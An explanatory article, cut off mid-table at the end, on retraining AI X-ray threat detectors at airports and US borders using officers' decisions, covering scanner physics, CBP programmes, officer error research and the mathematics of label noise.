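# Retraining AI X-ray threat detectors on officer feedback: label errors, feedback loops and distribution shift

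## X-ray screening, threat detectors and the retraining loop

X-ray screening inspects bags, parcels, cargo and vehicles without opening them. A scanner passes X-rays through the object, an officer studies the image, and staff search only what looks suspicious. Airports use X-ray screening mainly to find weapons and explosives, while customs and border agencies look for drugs, cash, weapons and hidden people. A *threat* is anything the screening is meant to find. A threat detector, or detector, is an AI model that marks suspected threats in the image. Its signal to the officer is called an alarm.

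Volume is the main reason agencies want detectors. American airports handled 4.9 million carry-on bags and 1.3 million checked bags a day, according to Cartwright's *TSA Machine Learning Opportunities* (2018), a presentation for the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA). Land borders are also short of officers. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) scanned 8 per cent of passenger vehicles and 27 per cent of commercial vehicles on the southwest border in fiscal year 2024, according to *Land Port Inspections* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Congress has told CBP to plan for scanning all of them, but officials at all four field offices with new drive-through scanners told GAO they did not always have the staff to use them fully.

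Officers' daily work could also supply training data. A detector learns from labeled images, where the label is the answer the model should reproduce. Officers give an answer for every image they clear or send to search, and retraining on officer feedback means updating the detector with those answers. But an officer label, meaning one based on what an officer decided or recorded, can be wrong, and usually nobody finds out unless someone opens the bag.

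### How scanners form an image

A transmission scanner sends an X-ray beam through the object to a row of sensors on the far side. The object moves past the sensors, and the scanner builds the image line by line. For one material and one X-ray energy, the intensity that reaches the sensors is I = I₀e^(−μx), where I₀ is the intensity sent, x is the thickness of the material and μ is the attenuation coefficient for that material and energy. Each pixel records the total attenuation along one path through the object, so a knife under a laptop appears in the same pixels as the laptop, and a thick block of plastic can look as dark as a thin sheet of steel.

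Dual-energy scanners help tell the plastic from the steel. They measure each path at two X-ray energies, and the logarithm of each measurement gives μx at that energy. Dividing the low-energy value by the high-energy value cancels the thickness and leaves μ(low)/μ(high), which depends only on the material. At the energies common in baggage scanners, this ratio rises with atomic number, so the software can colour the image by material, usually orange for organic matter, blue for metal and green for materials in between. Explosives and drugs are mostly organic, but so are food and books, so colour narrows the search but can't identify a threat on its own. Where objects overlap, the ratio depends on all the materials in the path.

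A computed tomography (CT) scanner measures X-ray transmission through a bag from many angles and calculates the attenuation in each small volume. This produces a three-dimensional image that an officer can rotate and slice, and that shows a knife and a laptop as separate objects.

Vehicles and cargo need more penetrating beams. According to CBP figures reproduced by GAO, low-energy X-rays can penetrate 4 inches of steel and high-energy X-rays 11 to 13 inches. Travellers can stay in a vehicle during a low-energy scan but generally have to get out for a high-energy one. Some border scanners also record backscatter, the X-rays that bounce back towards the source. Backscatter shows drugs and explosives more clearly than transmission does, but it cannot get through thick or dense objects. Many systems combine both.

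### What a detector puts out

For each image, a detector typically produces a list of marks. Each mark consists of a box (the coordinates of a rectangle around the suspect area), a category such as "pistol", and a confidence score for that category, usually between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 means an 80 per cent chance of a pistol only if someone has compared past scores with what the bags really held and corrected the scale. The system's operator sets a threshold, and marks that score above it become alarms. A lower threshold catches more threats but also stops more harmless bags.

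CBP's *Non-Intrusive Inspection Integration (NII-I) Anomaly Detection Algorithm Statement of Work (SOW)* (2023) describes the output the agency wanted from prospective suppliers' algorithms for its vehicle scanners. CBP asked for a file with boxes around anomalies, preferably in COCO format, a widely used layout for labelled images, and ruled out proprietary formats. It also wanted counts of right and wrong classifications for every model, and suggested further measures. These included intersection over union (the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover) and mean average precision (mAP), a standard score for how well a model finds, names and locates objects.

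A detector for named objects, such as pistols, needs examples of those objects. An anomaly detector looks for a wider range of things and needs many images of ordinary loads so that it can mark departures from them. Agencies get these images from the *stream of commerce*, meaning images of ordinary bags or cargo that scanners collect during normal operation. CBP allowed either approach, and also asked for software to spot altered vehicles and to check a load against its declared contents.

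### From the scan to the search

*Transportation Security Apparatus, System, and Method to Analyze Images* (Kair and Waters, 2022), a US patent assigned to the Chertoff Group, describes a typical airport screening sequence. If the person reading the image sees no threat, a carry-on bag goes back to the passenger and a checked bag goes on to the aircraft. If they see one, the system alerts the checkpoint and diverts the bag to a search officer. The image reader and the search officer may be different people, and in this design they may be in different cities.

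A vehicle at a US land crossing goes through more stages. In the newer arrangement GAO described, the vehicle drives through a scanner before it reaches the inspection booth. Officers in a command centre review the image and send their verdict to the booth, where another officer interviews the driver and can refer the vehicle for secondary inspection. There, officers may use dogs, density meters or cameras on flexible tubes to narrow down the suspicious spot before they unload, dismantle or drill into anything. At Calexico, California, an officer noticed anomalies in the scan of a car in a trusted-traveller lane, and the search turned up about 200 pounds of methamphetamine. Such a scan makes a very good training example because the search confirmed the officer's suspicion.

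Most referrals do not lead to a seizure. According to CBP, early-stage scans led to almost 28,000 referrals of passenger vehicles and more than 15,000 of commercial vehicles in fiscal year 2024. CBP also told GAO that the two main types of early-stage scanner were involved in 82 seizures between May 2024 and May 2025. That is roughly one seizure for every 500 referrals, though the two periods only partly overlap. If a model were trained with every referred vehicle labeled as containing contraband, most of those labels would be wrong.

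### The four possible outcomes

Every screened item either contains a threat or does not, and the detector either raises an alarm or does not. The table shows an invented example of 100,000 bags, 100 of which contain a threat.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Threat present** | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives, or misses) |
| **No threat present** | 4,995 (false positives, or false alarms) | 94,905 (true negatives) |

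*Prevalence* is the share of screened items that contain a threat, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1 per cent. *Sensitivity* is the share of threats that the detector finds, here 90 out of 100. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless items that trigger an alarm, here 4,995 out of 99,900, or 5 per cent. Because threats are so rare, only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are genuine, about one in 57. Accuracy is also a poor guide at such low prevalence, since a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

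Filling in the table requires *ground truth*, which is what the bag or vehicle actually contained, as established by a thorough search or by planting the item. An agency that searches only after an alarm can fill in the left-hand column but must guess the right. Kair and Waters wrote that agencies typically derive their detection and false alarm rates from laboratory tests, and estimate actual detection rates at checkpoints by extrapolating from a small number of covert tests. They also complained that checkpoints had no database recording how accurate officers' decisions were.

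### The loop, step by step

A complete retraining loop has seven steps.

1. **Scan.** The scanner produces an image and the system gives it an identifier, along with the time, the place and the type of machine.
2. **Alarm.** The detector scores the image, and marks above the threshold appear on the officer's screen. A careful system stores the score and the version of the model too. Without them, an auditor cannot tell later whether the officer reached a decision alone or after a prompt.
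3. **Officer decision.** The officer clears the item or sends it to search. Officers miss threats and also stop harmless bags, so this step yields an opinion.
4. **Search result.** If somebody opens the item, that person records what was there. A cleared item normally gets no search and so produces no result.
5. **Stored label.** The system attaches an answer to the image. It may take the officer's decision, the search result or both, and a record that merges them loses the difference between opinion and ground truth. A search note such as "pistol in side pocket" also describes the bag as a whole. For a detector that draws boxes, someone still has to mark the pistol in the image.
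6. **Retraining.** Engineers add the newly labelled images to the older ones. A training program runs the images through the model, compares the output with the labels, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce the difference. The program has no access to the bag itself, so a wrong label counts for as much as a right one unless the engineers intervene.
7. **Release.** Engineers test the new version and install it on the scanners, where its alarms help to shape the next round of officers' decisions.

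The last step closes a *feedback loop*, a cycle in which a detector's output affects the data for its own next training.

Equipment limits can interrupt this process before training begins. GAO reported in September 2025 that CBP's older stand-alone scanners need each vendor's own software for reviewing images and cannot attach officers' decisions to the scans. With these scanners, step five has to happen in another system or not at all. CBP wants a common viewer that would remove this limit, and it closed its first solicitation for one in January 2025.

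### Locked, periodic and continuous updating

Systems vary a good deal in how often they go through the last two steps, and the term "learning system" obscures this. A *locked* model keeps the same weights after release, so given the same image and settings, it produces the same marks next year as today. A test result therefore stays valid as long as the incoming images stay similar. Officers may still send feedback, but it accumulates until someone decides to use it.

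With *periodic retraining*, engineers collect a batch of labelled images, train a new version of the detector, and release it after testing. Each version does not change while in use, so an auditor can match every alarm to the version that raised it. If a new version performs worse, the operator can return to the previous one.

*Continuous updating* changes the model's weights during operation, after each new label or small batch of labels. The model could adapt to a new kind of concealment within hours, but it could learn from a run of mistaken labels just as quickly. Test results from a week earlier would no longer describe the model in use. If each scanner updated from its own officers' labels, every lane in an airport would end up with a different model.

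### CBP's anomaly detection programme

Among public documents, CBP's come closest to a government order for a retraining loop. CBP (2023) published the final solicitation on 14 April of that year and gave companies two weeks to respond. The statement of work covered a base year and four option years. CBP would supply the training images, and suppliers would maintain the model, including retraining it for "model drift and data drift", meaning that the model's performance or its incoming data had moved away from what they were at training. CBP also asked for support to make the product a "continually learning and improving system" that could adapt as smugglers changed their methods.

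That phrase suggests continuous updating, but other clauses in the document point towards periodic releases. CBP barred the model from using additional services over the internet. Suppliers had to put changes to working systems through the agency's change-management process and hand over their training and validation logs. At the end of the contract, they had to return all data, including any they had labelled for training. A model that retrained itself at the roadside would fit badly with those rules. The list of deliverables called for retraining but did not specify whether the labels would come from officers' decisions or another source.

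CBP awarded three contracts for developing algorithms in 2023 and a fourth for independent review, according to GAO. Pangiam (2023), a travel-technology company that BigBear.ai later bought, announced that it had won a prime contract and would work with West Virginia University. FedScoop's *CBP still working toward anomaly detection algorithms at the border*, published the year after Pangiam's sale, reported that the agency's earlier privacy paperwork described a pilot for 2023 and 2024. The developers would have around one million images of trucks and cars and a modest first task of deciding whether a truck or trailer was empty. The article also quoted a CBP spokesperson as saying that the agency was working with suppliers to move the algorithms from testing to "operational readiness". In September 2025, GAO reported that the wider programme for integrating scanners was still in the early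 stages of evaluating its new technologies. These sources confirm contracts, images and testing, but they do not show a detector in routine use at the border that CBP retrains on its officers' decisions.

CBP approached industry again with its *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026), posted on 29 April with replies due by 30 May, seeking AI tools to help officers judge images from large vehicle scanners. A request for information gathers ideas from industry without committing the agency to buy anything. Washington Technology's *CBP seeks AI solutions to keep pace with rising volumes* (2026) reported that the scanners were producing tens of thousands of images a day, and that CBP wanted algorithms that plug into its own data platforms rather than a supplier's proprietary one. CBP's requests included software that highlights areas of interest and assigns risk scores, as MeriTalk, a news site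 on government technology, also noted. If CBP keeps the platform, it can also keep the images and labels when it changes supplier, which would make a retraining loop easier to audit.

Both news accounts mention a "human-in-the-loop" approach, which means that an officer stays in charge of the decision. The term does not imply that the officer's decisions are used to retrain the detector, and neither account mentions retraining.

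CBP's headline performance measures would not show whether retraining had helped, because they don't measure how much contraband the detectors miss. In its follow-up on the 2025 audit, GAO reported that CBP had dropped two ill-defined targets for inspection and examination. CBP now tracks how much of the time its scanners are available, how long they are down and how long they run between failures.

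### What makers and a patent describe

Two manufacturers have made public statements about learning from use, each describing its own products. In its *X-Ray FAQ*, Athena Security invites customers to scan special items they need to detect and send the images to its engineers, who use them to update that customer's local model. This is periodic retraining on staged examples, and the labels are ground truth because the customer knows what went into the scanner. For a coming release of its app, Athena plans something closer to officer feedback, a single button that lets an operator tag an object on the screen and send the image off for training. Such a tag would be an officer label, and items the operator overlooked would not be tagged.

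The other claim concerns a scanner for schools and event venues from the American maker Astrophysics. In the trade-magazine article *Astrophysics explores the human factor in security screening*, Thorpe writes that the scanner's algorithm improves by using "real screening data collected during system operation", and that the company can send training updates to all networked machines. Thorpe does not explain who labels the data. Company staff could label it afterwards without using the officers' decisions.

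The patent by Kair and Waters contains the fullest public design for a loop that includes search results. After opening the bag, the search officer enters "confirmed threat" or "confirmed no-threat". The entry can go to the person who read the image, as a lesson or a mark on their record, and to the learning system as training material. The system adds images of verified threats to the training set. A central system retrains the model on feedback from every site and periodically updates the copies at the checkpoints.

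Two further features address gaps in ordinary search results. Laboratory technicians would build many bags containing real threats each day and add the scans, unannounced, to officers' normal work. Because the contents are known, the scans would test both the officers and the detector and provide training images with ground truth. The design also allows checks on selected decisions whether or not the reader saw a threat, which would produce some evidence about cleared bags.

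The patent is ambiguous about what feedback the model trains on. In the abstract, it trains on whether an object was "observed in the image", which is a judgement by the person or software that read the scan, but in the detailed description the system sends back the result of the physical search. Anyone building the system would have to choose, and only the search result can correct a reader who mistook a hair dryer for a gun. An invention can be patented without being built, and this patent offers no evidence of a working installation.

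TSA's published plans are older and less specific. In slides from 2018, Cartwright described plans to collect stream-of-commerce images across American airports, identify what the bags contained, and put the data in a common database for scanner makers and outside developers. The plans in the slides do not include using officers' decisions as labels, and they reflect what the agency hoped to do at the time.

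None of these documents reports a measured result from an officer-feedback loop, such as a detector's sensitivity or false alarm rate before and after retraining on officers' decisions. CBP has not published such figures for its suppliers' algorithms either. Measuring the effect of retraining would require running the old and new versions of a detector on the same set of scans with known contents that neither version was trained on. Agencies and manufacturers may have such figures but keep them private, since a published detection rate could help smugglers.

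## What an officer's decision says about a bag

An officer at an X-ray screen decides whether a bag can go on or needs opening, but training a detector requires knowing whether the bag contained a threat. Threats are so rare that cleared bags are nearly always harmless, but the few that do contain threats include the ones the detector most needs to be trained on. Engineers call disagreement between training labels and ground truth *label noise*, and how much of it a checkpoint produces depends on which of its records are used as labels.

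### What each record proves

When an officer clears a bag on screen, the record shows that one person looked at the image for a few seconds and saw no reason to open the bag. In the experiments reported in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019), professional officers took an average of five to seven seconds to clear a harmless bag correctly. The clearance is very likely to be right, mainly because almost every bag is harmless.

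An officer dismisses an alarm by judging that the item the detector marked is harmless and sending the bag on unopened. Most dismissals are correct because most alarms are false. But training on a wrong dismissal would teach the detector to ignore a threat it had found. An officer who dismisses an alarm on a laptop may not have studied the rest of the image, and if the screen showed three marks, a single "clear" does not show that the officer considered all three. The alarm may also have influenced the officer's decision.

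A search that finds nothing is better evidence, but how much better depends on why the officer ordered the search and how far it went. Airports search many bags because they break packing rules, such as those on liquids over 100 ml or laptops left inside, as Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. A search officer who takes out a bottle and lets the passenger go has not shown that the bag was free of knives. At the European airport in that study, the follow-up could be a hand search or a test for traces of explosives, and a negative explosives test does not show whether the bag contains a gun. Some national rules also require a fixed percentage of hand searches, so a search does not prove that anyone was suspicious.

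The strongest ordinary record is of a search that found an item. It proves that the item was in the bag, but not that it was the object the officer had noticed on the screen or the only prohibited item there. An officer who has just found a penknife could stop looking, a tendency radiologists call "satisfaction of search". If a database records both water bottles and pistols only as "prohibited item found", a detector trained on it will mostly learn to recognise water bottles, which are found far more often.

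Threat image projection software inserts a stored image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and logs whether the officer notices it. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, 2.9 per cent of images contained a projection. If the officer pressed the threat button, the system revealed the projected item, and the officer then had to judge the bag again without it. The log provides ground truth about the inserted object and whether the officer noticed it, but not about what the passenger had packed.

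A retraining database can easily mislabel a passenger's bag when a gun image has been projected onto it. If the database stores the bag's original image and labels it from the officer's press of the threat button, the detector will train on a "gun" image with no gun in it. Storing the combined image avoids that mistake but includes visual flaws from the projection, which a detector could learn to recognise instead of the weapons. In an earlier study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, officers judged about a third of one airport's projected images to contain such flaws and look unrealistic.

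Noticing a projection is some evidence that an officer can find real threats. Buser and colleagues compared almost 1.2 million projections, shown to 728 officers over four years, with about 1,200 covert tests in which people carried real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher on projections had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of finding the real item. But officers found only 79 per cent of the real items, a lower rate than for projections. An officer who notices 90 per cent of projections will probably find a smaller share of real threats, and a label-correction method that treated the projection score as the officer's true accuracy would give the officer's decisions too much weight.

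### What to log

Most of these ambiguities disappear if the checkpoint records the circumstances along with each decision. The table lists the information a retraining team would need for every bag.

| Field | What to store |
|---|---|
| Image | The scanner's raw data for every view and energy, and the picture the officer saw, with any projected item in a separate file |
| Scanner | Machine, model, software version and settings |
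| Alarm shown | Each mark's box, category and score, the detector version and threshold, and whether the officer saw the marks before deciding |
| Officer's view | Decision, suspected item and its place in the image, confidence, seconds taken, minutes since the session began, and a coded identity |
| Search depth | The reason for the search, and whether it was an explosives test, a look at one object or a full unpacking |
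| Result | Every item found, with its category and position, or an explicit "nothing found" |

The fields for search depth and result need separate entries for "no search", "nothing found" and "result not entered". If all three are left blank, a training program will probably treat the blank as "harmless". When an officer dismisses an alarm, the officer's answer should be attached to each mark rather than to the whole bag. When a search finds an item, the search officer should confirm whether it was the suspected object, ideally by touching the item on the stored image.

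US border systems already hold some of this information. *Non-Intrusive Inspection and Detection for Border Security*, a 2021 leaflet from the US government laboratory PNNL, describes databases for US Customs and Border Protection that combine inspection data, officers' decisions and machine-learning analysis.

Staged bags avoid this problem because their contents are known. Liang, Sigman and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening*, collected 13,786 images this way for a project funded by the TSA. Their team packed the bags, scanned them, and drew a tight box around each threat by hand. The work took a little over 400 hours, or less than two minutes per image. Officer labels may take less work to collect, but someone would still have to draw boxes around the threats.

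### A million bags

The choice of which record to use as the label matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. A million bags pass through a checkpoint, and 200 of them contain a threat. Officers send 50,000 bags to be searched and find 160 of the threats. The example assumes for now that a search always finds a threat if the bag contains one, so the other 40 threats went through in bags that officers cleared.

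| Rule for the label "threat" | Bags labelled "threat" | Of these, correct | Bags labelled "harmless" | Of these, wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Officer sent the bag to search | 50,000 | 160 (0.32%) | 950,000 | 40 (0.004%) |
| Search found a threat | 160 | 160 (100%) | 999,840 | 40 (0.004%) |

"Sent to search" is unusable as a label because 49,840 of the 50,000 positive examples are harmless bags. A detector trained on them would at best learn which bags officers find suspicious, including those with badly packed electronics.

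Using "threat found" as the label removes every false positive and leaves only 40 of 999,840 negative labels wrong, or 0.004 per cent. That percentage is small because almost all the bags are harmless. But those 40 bags hold 20 per cent of all the threats that came through, so the training data contain 40 threats labelled "harmless" and 160 labelled "threat".

Spot checks would be unlikely to reveal the problem. If auditors could somehow open 10,000 randomly chosen bags labeled harmless, they would find 0.4 threats on average. About two times in three they would find none, and they might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the labels were accurate.

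A stricter rule would train only on the searched bags, with 160 labelled "threat" and 49,840 labelled "harmless". If searches are perfect, all of those labels are correct, but the 40 missed threats drop out of the data, along with 950,000 bags that officers thought looked ordinary. In practice, searches also miss threats. If 10 of the 40 missed threats had been in searched bags, the database would list them as confirmed harmless, and an engineer would have little reason to doubt those labels.

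### Why officers get bags wrong

Objects overlap in a transmission image, so an officer looking for a knife may have to spot a thin edge behind a laptop. A second view helps unless the knife is end-on in one view and hidden in the other. In the covert tests that Buser and colleagues analysed, the airport rated each test's complexity on three levels. Their statistical model implies that an average officer at the baseline checkpoint would find a gun about 82 per cent of the time in the simplest tests, 61 per cent in the middle group and 35 per cent in the most complex. The quality-control team reviewed each test's difficulty afterwards, when it may have known the result, so the real gap could be smaller, but it would still matter unless it were much smaller.

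Officers also miss more prohibited items when the items are unfamiliar. Sterchi and colleagues gave 31 certified officers 128 bag images, half of which contained a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item. Half of the prohibited items came from the airport's own training system and the rest were new. Among the 21 officers in the main analysis, the average officer found 79 per cent of the familiar items but only 58 per cent of the new ones. The new items included knives shaped differently from those in training, such as an Asian combat knife. Officers are therefore most likely to mark a threat as harmless when it is of a new kind, which is the kind of example a retraining programme most needs from them.

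Time pressure and tiredness seem to harm detection most when they occur together. European rules limit continuous X-ray reading to 20 minutes. For *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues had the regulator's permission to let 22 officers at an international airport work for up to an hour at a time over four months. The share of projected threats the officers found fell during a session only when the flow of bags was heavy. In an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, officers reading more than 5.4 images a minute found 94 per cent of projected threats at first, 92 per cent after 20 minutes and 87 per cent after 30. At slower rates, their performance held steady.

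The field study probably slightly understates the risk of long sessions, because officers could stop when tired and sessions averaged 35 minutes. But *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) also found no decline in performance during an hour-long simulation, with or without breaks.

In the field study by Buser and colleagues, officers kept finding projections as a session went on, but they decided faster and sent fewer bags to search. They were therefore more likely to label a borderline bag clear late in a session than at the start, so the log should include how many minutes the officer had worked.

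### The low-prevalence effect

People are more likely to miss a target simply because targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among pictures of other objects on a cluttered background. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. The volunteers were not security officers, but even in the rarest condition, targets were 50 times as common as in the million bags above.

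In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe and colleagues (2013) tested 125 newly trained American airport officers on five sets of simulated bags. Half of the bags in the fourth set contained threats, compared with at most 5 per cent in each of the other four. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reported that officers did better in the fourth set and that the improvement carried over to the fifth, when threats were rare again. Only the fourth set came with feedback on the officers' answers, so the design cannot separate the effect of seeing more threats from the effect of learning about mistakes.

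The rarity of each item matters as well as the overall rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a mobile game based on baggage screening found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Often finding oversized shampoo bottles may therefore do little to help an officer spot a bomb.

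Researchers have argued for two decades about why people miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare. One possibility is that people shift their decision criterion, which in signal detection theory is the amount of evidence an image must give before a viewer reports a threat. If people demand more evidence when threats are rare, they miss a larger share of them but also raise fewer false alarms. Their ability to tell threats from harmless objects, called discrimination, need not change.

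*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest synthesis so far, supports this account. It pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that low prevalence moved the criterion towards "nothing there" by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, with no reliable change in discrimination. Professionals showed the effect about as much as novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the most extreme results and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger also found that prevalence shifted the criterion in their simulation with professional officers.

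The rival explanation is that people stop searching too soon. After hundreds of bags without a threat, an officer learns that a quick look is usually enough. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of eye-tracking research, reports that people look at fewer objects per image as threats become rarer, which a change in criterion alone would not explain. In 2010, Wolfe and Van Wert combined the two accounts in a model with one threshold for calling an object a threat and another for giving up the search. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) also describes the usual laboratory pattern as a stricter criterion and a shorter search when no target is present. Some laboratory misses also seem to be response errors, which people correct if they can take back their last answer. An undo button is worth having for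 these errors, but it can't prevent a miss when the officer never looked at the threat.

An officer who noticed an odd shape but cleared the bag may record low confidence in the log, and a second reader with a lower threshold could flag the bag. If the officer stopped searching before reaching the shape, they would have no reason to feel unsure, so a confidence rating would not help identify the miss.

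Sterchi and colleagues showed that the same officers label equally difficult images differently when only their decision criterion changes. In half of the trials, the researchers told officers to clear a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Officers then found 90 per cent of the familiar threats instead of 79, and 71 per cent of the new ones instead of 58, while false alarms rose from 9 to 25 per cent. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at the threat's location about as often under either instruction. If an airport changes its search policy between two retraining rounds, the labels from those rounds will therefore mean different things.

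The same experiment exposed a trap in scoring officers. The usual measure of discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of threats found, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. It assumes that the evidence varies equally for bags with and without threats. In X-ray images it varies more for threats, probably because some are obvious and others nearly invisible. An alternative measure allows for this:

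dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

Here s is the spread for harmless bags divided by the spread for threats, and is about 0.5 to 0.6 in most X-ray experiments. For familiar threats, d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01 when officers became readier to search, as though they had got worse at the job. With s set to 0.6, dₐ stayed roughly level, at 2.03 and 2.08. A retraining team that weighted officers' labels by d′ would penalise officers who search more bags, even if they could tell threats from harmless objects just as well. This bias in d′ might also explain part of the disagreement over prevalence, but not all of it. The 2013 study of new officers found lower d′ when threats were rare, whereas the bias would make it higher.

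Feedback can make the effect worse. In the synthesis by Caruso and colleagues, the criterion shifted further in experiments where people were told after every image whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing there, which strengthens the habit of answering "clear". Under the patent by Kair and Waters, search results would go back to the person who read the image. Since most searches find nothing, this might lead officers to search less, so that more missed threats are labelled "harmless". Nobody seems to have tested this at a checkpoint. Projections could offset the effect because they give officers some successes.

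### Why errors cluster on hard items

If officers missed threats at random, the 40 missed threats in the million bags would resemble the 160 they found, and a second look would catch most of them. In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024) tested whether misses are random by showing people the same displays twice and asking them to find a letter T among Ls. Let P₁ and P₂ be the shares of targets missed on the first and second showings. If misses were random, people would miss P₁ × P₂ of the targets both times. If people always missed the same targets, the share missed both times would equal the smaller of P₁ and P₂.

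With clear letters on a plain grey background, double misses were about as common as chance predicts. When the researchers used letters of varying contrast on a mottled background, roughly like the texture of a mammogram, people repeatedly missed some of the faint ones. The share of targets that a person consistently fails to find is

d = (P₁₂ − P₁P₂) / (1 − P₁ − P₂ + P₁₂)

where P₁₂ is the share missed both times. (This d has nothing to do with d′.) Suppose an officer misses 20 per cent of planted threats on each of two readings, and 12 per cent on both. Chance alone would give 4 per cent. The formula gives d = 0.08 / 0.72, so about 11 per cent of the threats are effectively invisible to this officer, who misses a further 10 per cent of the rest at random.

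If errors were random at 20 per cent, a second reading would leave 8 of the 40 missed threats undiscovered. At the rate of double misses in this example, it would leave 24. The remaining errors would also be concentrated in the kinds of threat that are hardest to see, so the training data would be least reliable for those kinds. Li and colleagues tested students and online volunteers on letters, so applying their findings to airport officers is an inference, but the results for unfamiliar items and complex covert tests are consistent with it.

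### Agreement between officers

An obvious way to look for bad labels is to have two officers read the same image separately. The simplest measure, the percentage of bags on which they agree, is nearly useless here. Suppose two officers read the same 10,000 bags and each sends 500 to search.

| | Officer B searches | Officer B clears |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Officer A searches** | 300 | 200 |
| **Officer A clears** | 200 | 9,300 |

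The two officers agree on 9,600 of the 10,000 bags, or 96 per cent. But two people who each picked 500 bags at random would agree on 90.5 per cent, because both would clear most of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It is (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / 0.095, or 0.58, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When one officer wanted a search, the other agreed only 60 per cent of the time.

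These figures are invented. There seems to be no published study of how often two working airport officers agree about the same real bags, so an agency would have to measure this itself.

A high kappa would not show that the labels were right. Two officers from the same training course may both fail to recognise a new type of knife, and both may stop the same harmless hair dryer. Their answers are also not independent if both saw the detector's alarm or if the second knew the first's decision. Low agreement can mislead too, because one officer may have a lower threshold for ordering a search, like the officers in the experiment with two instructions, or may be stricter about liquids. Asking each officer to mark the suspicious object would show whether they disagreed about a threat or about the packing rules.

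Planted threats give a firmer test because they show whether two officers miss the same things. The calculation by Li and colleagues can be adapted by treating the two officers as the two readings, but it needs some care. If half of the planted threats are easy and each officer misses 5 per cent of them, and half are hard and each misses 45 per cent, then each officer misses 25 per cent overall. Multiplying the two overall rates predicts that both will miss 6.25 per cent of the threats, but they will both miss 10.25 per cent even if their errors are independent on every item. The excess comes entirely from the mixture of easy and hard items, since each officer has at least a 55 per cent chance of detecting any threat in the set.

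An auditor should therefore compare officers' decisions on items of similar difficulty before concluding that the officers share a blind spot. The reason they miss the same items matters little when choosing which labels to add to the training set. Whether the cause is a shared blind spot or the difficulty of the items, a second "clear" is weaker evidence than it appears, and weakest for the items that are hardest to see. Where two officers disagree, opening the bag before it leaves the checkpoint can settle who was right, whereas a third opinion on the image may repeat the mistake.

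## How wrong labels change the detector, and how to correct them

Even at a careful checkpoint, some training labels will be wrong. The harm they do depends on how many there are and which images have them. Researchers distinguish three types of label noise.

- **Random noise** gives every label the same chance of being wrong, as typing errors might.
- **Class-dependent noise** has a different error rate for each true class. For example, 20 per cent of all threats might be labelled harmless, however easy or hard they are to see.
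- **Image-dependent noise** varies with the image itself. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives medical image diagnosis as the standard example. Officers' errors are also of this type, since officers miss more threats in cluttered bags and more threats of unfamiliar kinds.

### What probability the detector learns

The simplest case is a model that gives each bag a single probability of containing a threat. With enough data, standard training brings that probability close to the share of similar-looking images that are labelled "threat". Wrong labels distort that share, and so distort the probability the model learns.

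Let p be the true probability that a bag with a given appearance contains a threat. Let a be the rate at which threats are labelled harmless, and b the rate at which harmless bags are labelled as threats. A bag can get the label "threat" in two ways. Either it contains a threat and the label is right, which has probability p(1 − a), or it is harmless and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − p)b. Adding the two gives

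noisy probability = (1 − a − b)p + b

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.05, a bag with a true probability of 0.9 gets a score of 0.725, one with 0.5 gets 0.425, and one with 0.1 gets 0.125. If the alarm threshold stays at 0.5, the detector won't flag any bag whose true probability is below 0.6. But the bags are still ranked correctly, so lowering the threshold to 0.425 fully corrects the error. For an intended threshold of 0.5, the corrected value is (1 − a + b)/2. This correction requires a + b to be less than 1, because at exactly 1 the label carries no information about the bag.

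A detector can therefore learn to rank bags correctly from very noisy labels, but engineers may struggle to tell that it has. A common measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a random threat scores higher than a random harmless bag. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, showed that class-dependent noise changes it to

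noisy AUC = (1 − u − v) × true AUC + (u + v)/2

where u is the share of "threat" labels that are wrong and v the share of "harmless" labels that are wrong. In the million-bag example, 99.68 per cent of the bags sent to search were harmless. Against those labels, a perfect detector would score 0.502, when guessing scores 0.5.

### When no threshold works

With image-dependent noise, a and b differ from image to image, and the ranking of the bags can change. If only confirmed finds count as threats, b is zero. Based on the covert tests that Buser and colleagues analysed, a is then about 0.18 for guns in simple bags and 0.65 for guns in complex ones.

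| Image | True probability of a gun | Share of guns labelled harmless | Learned probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
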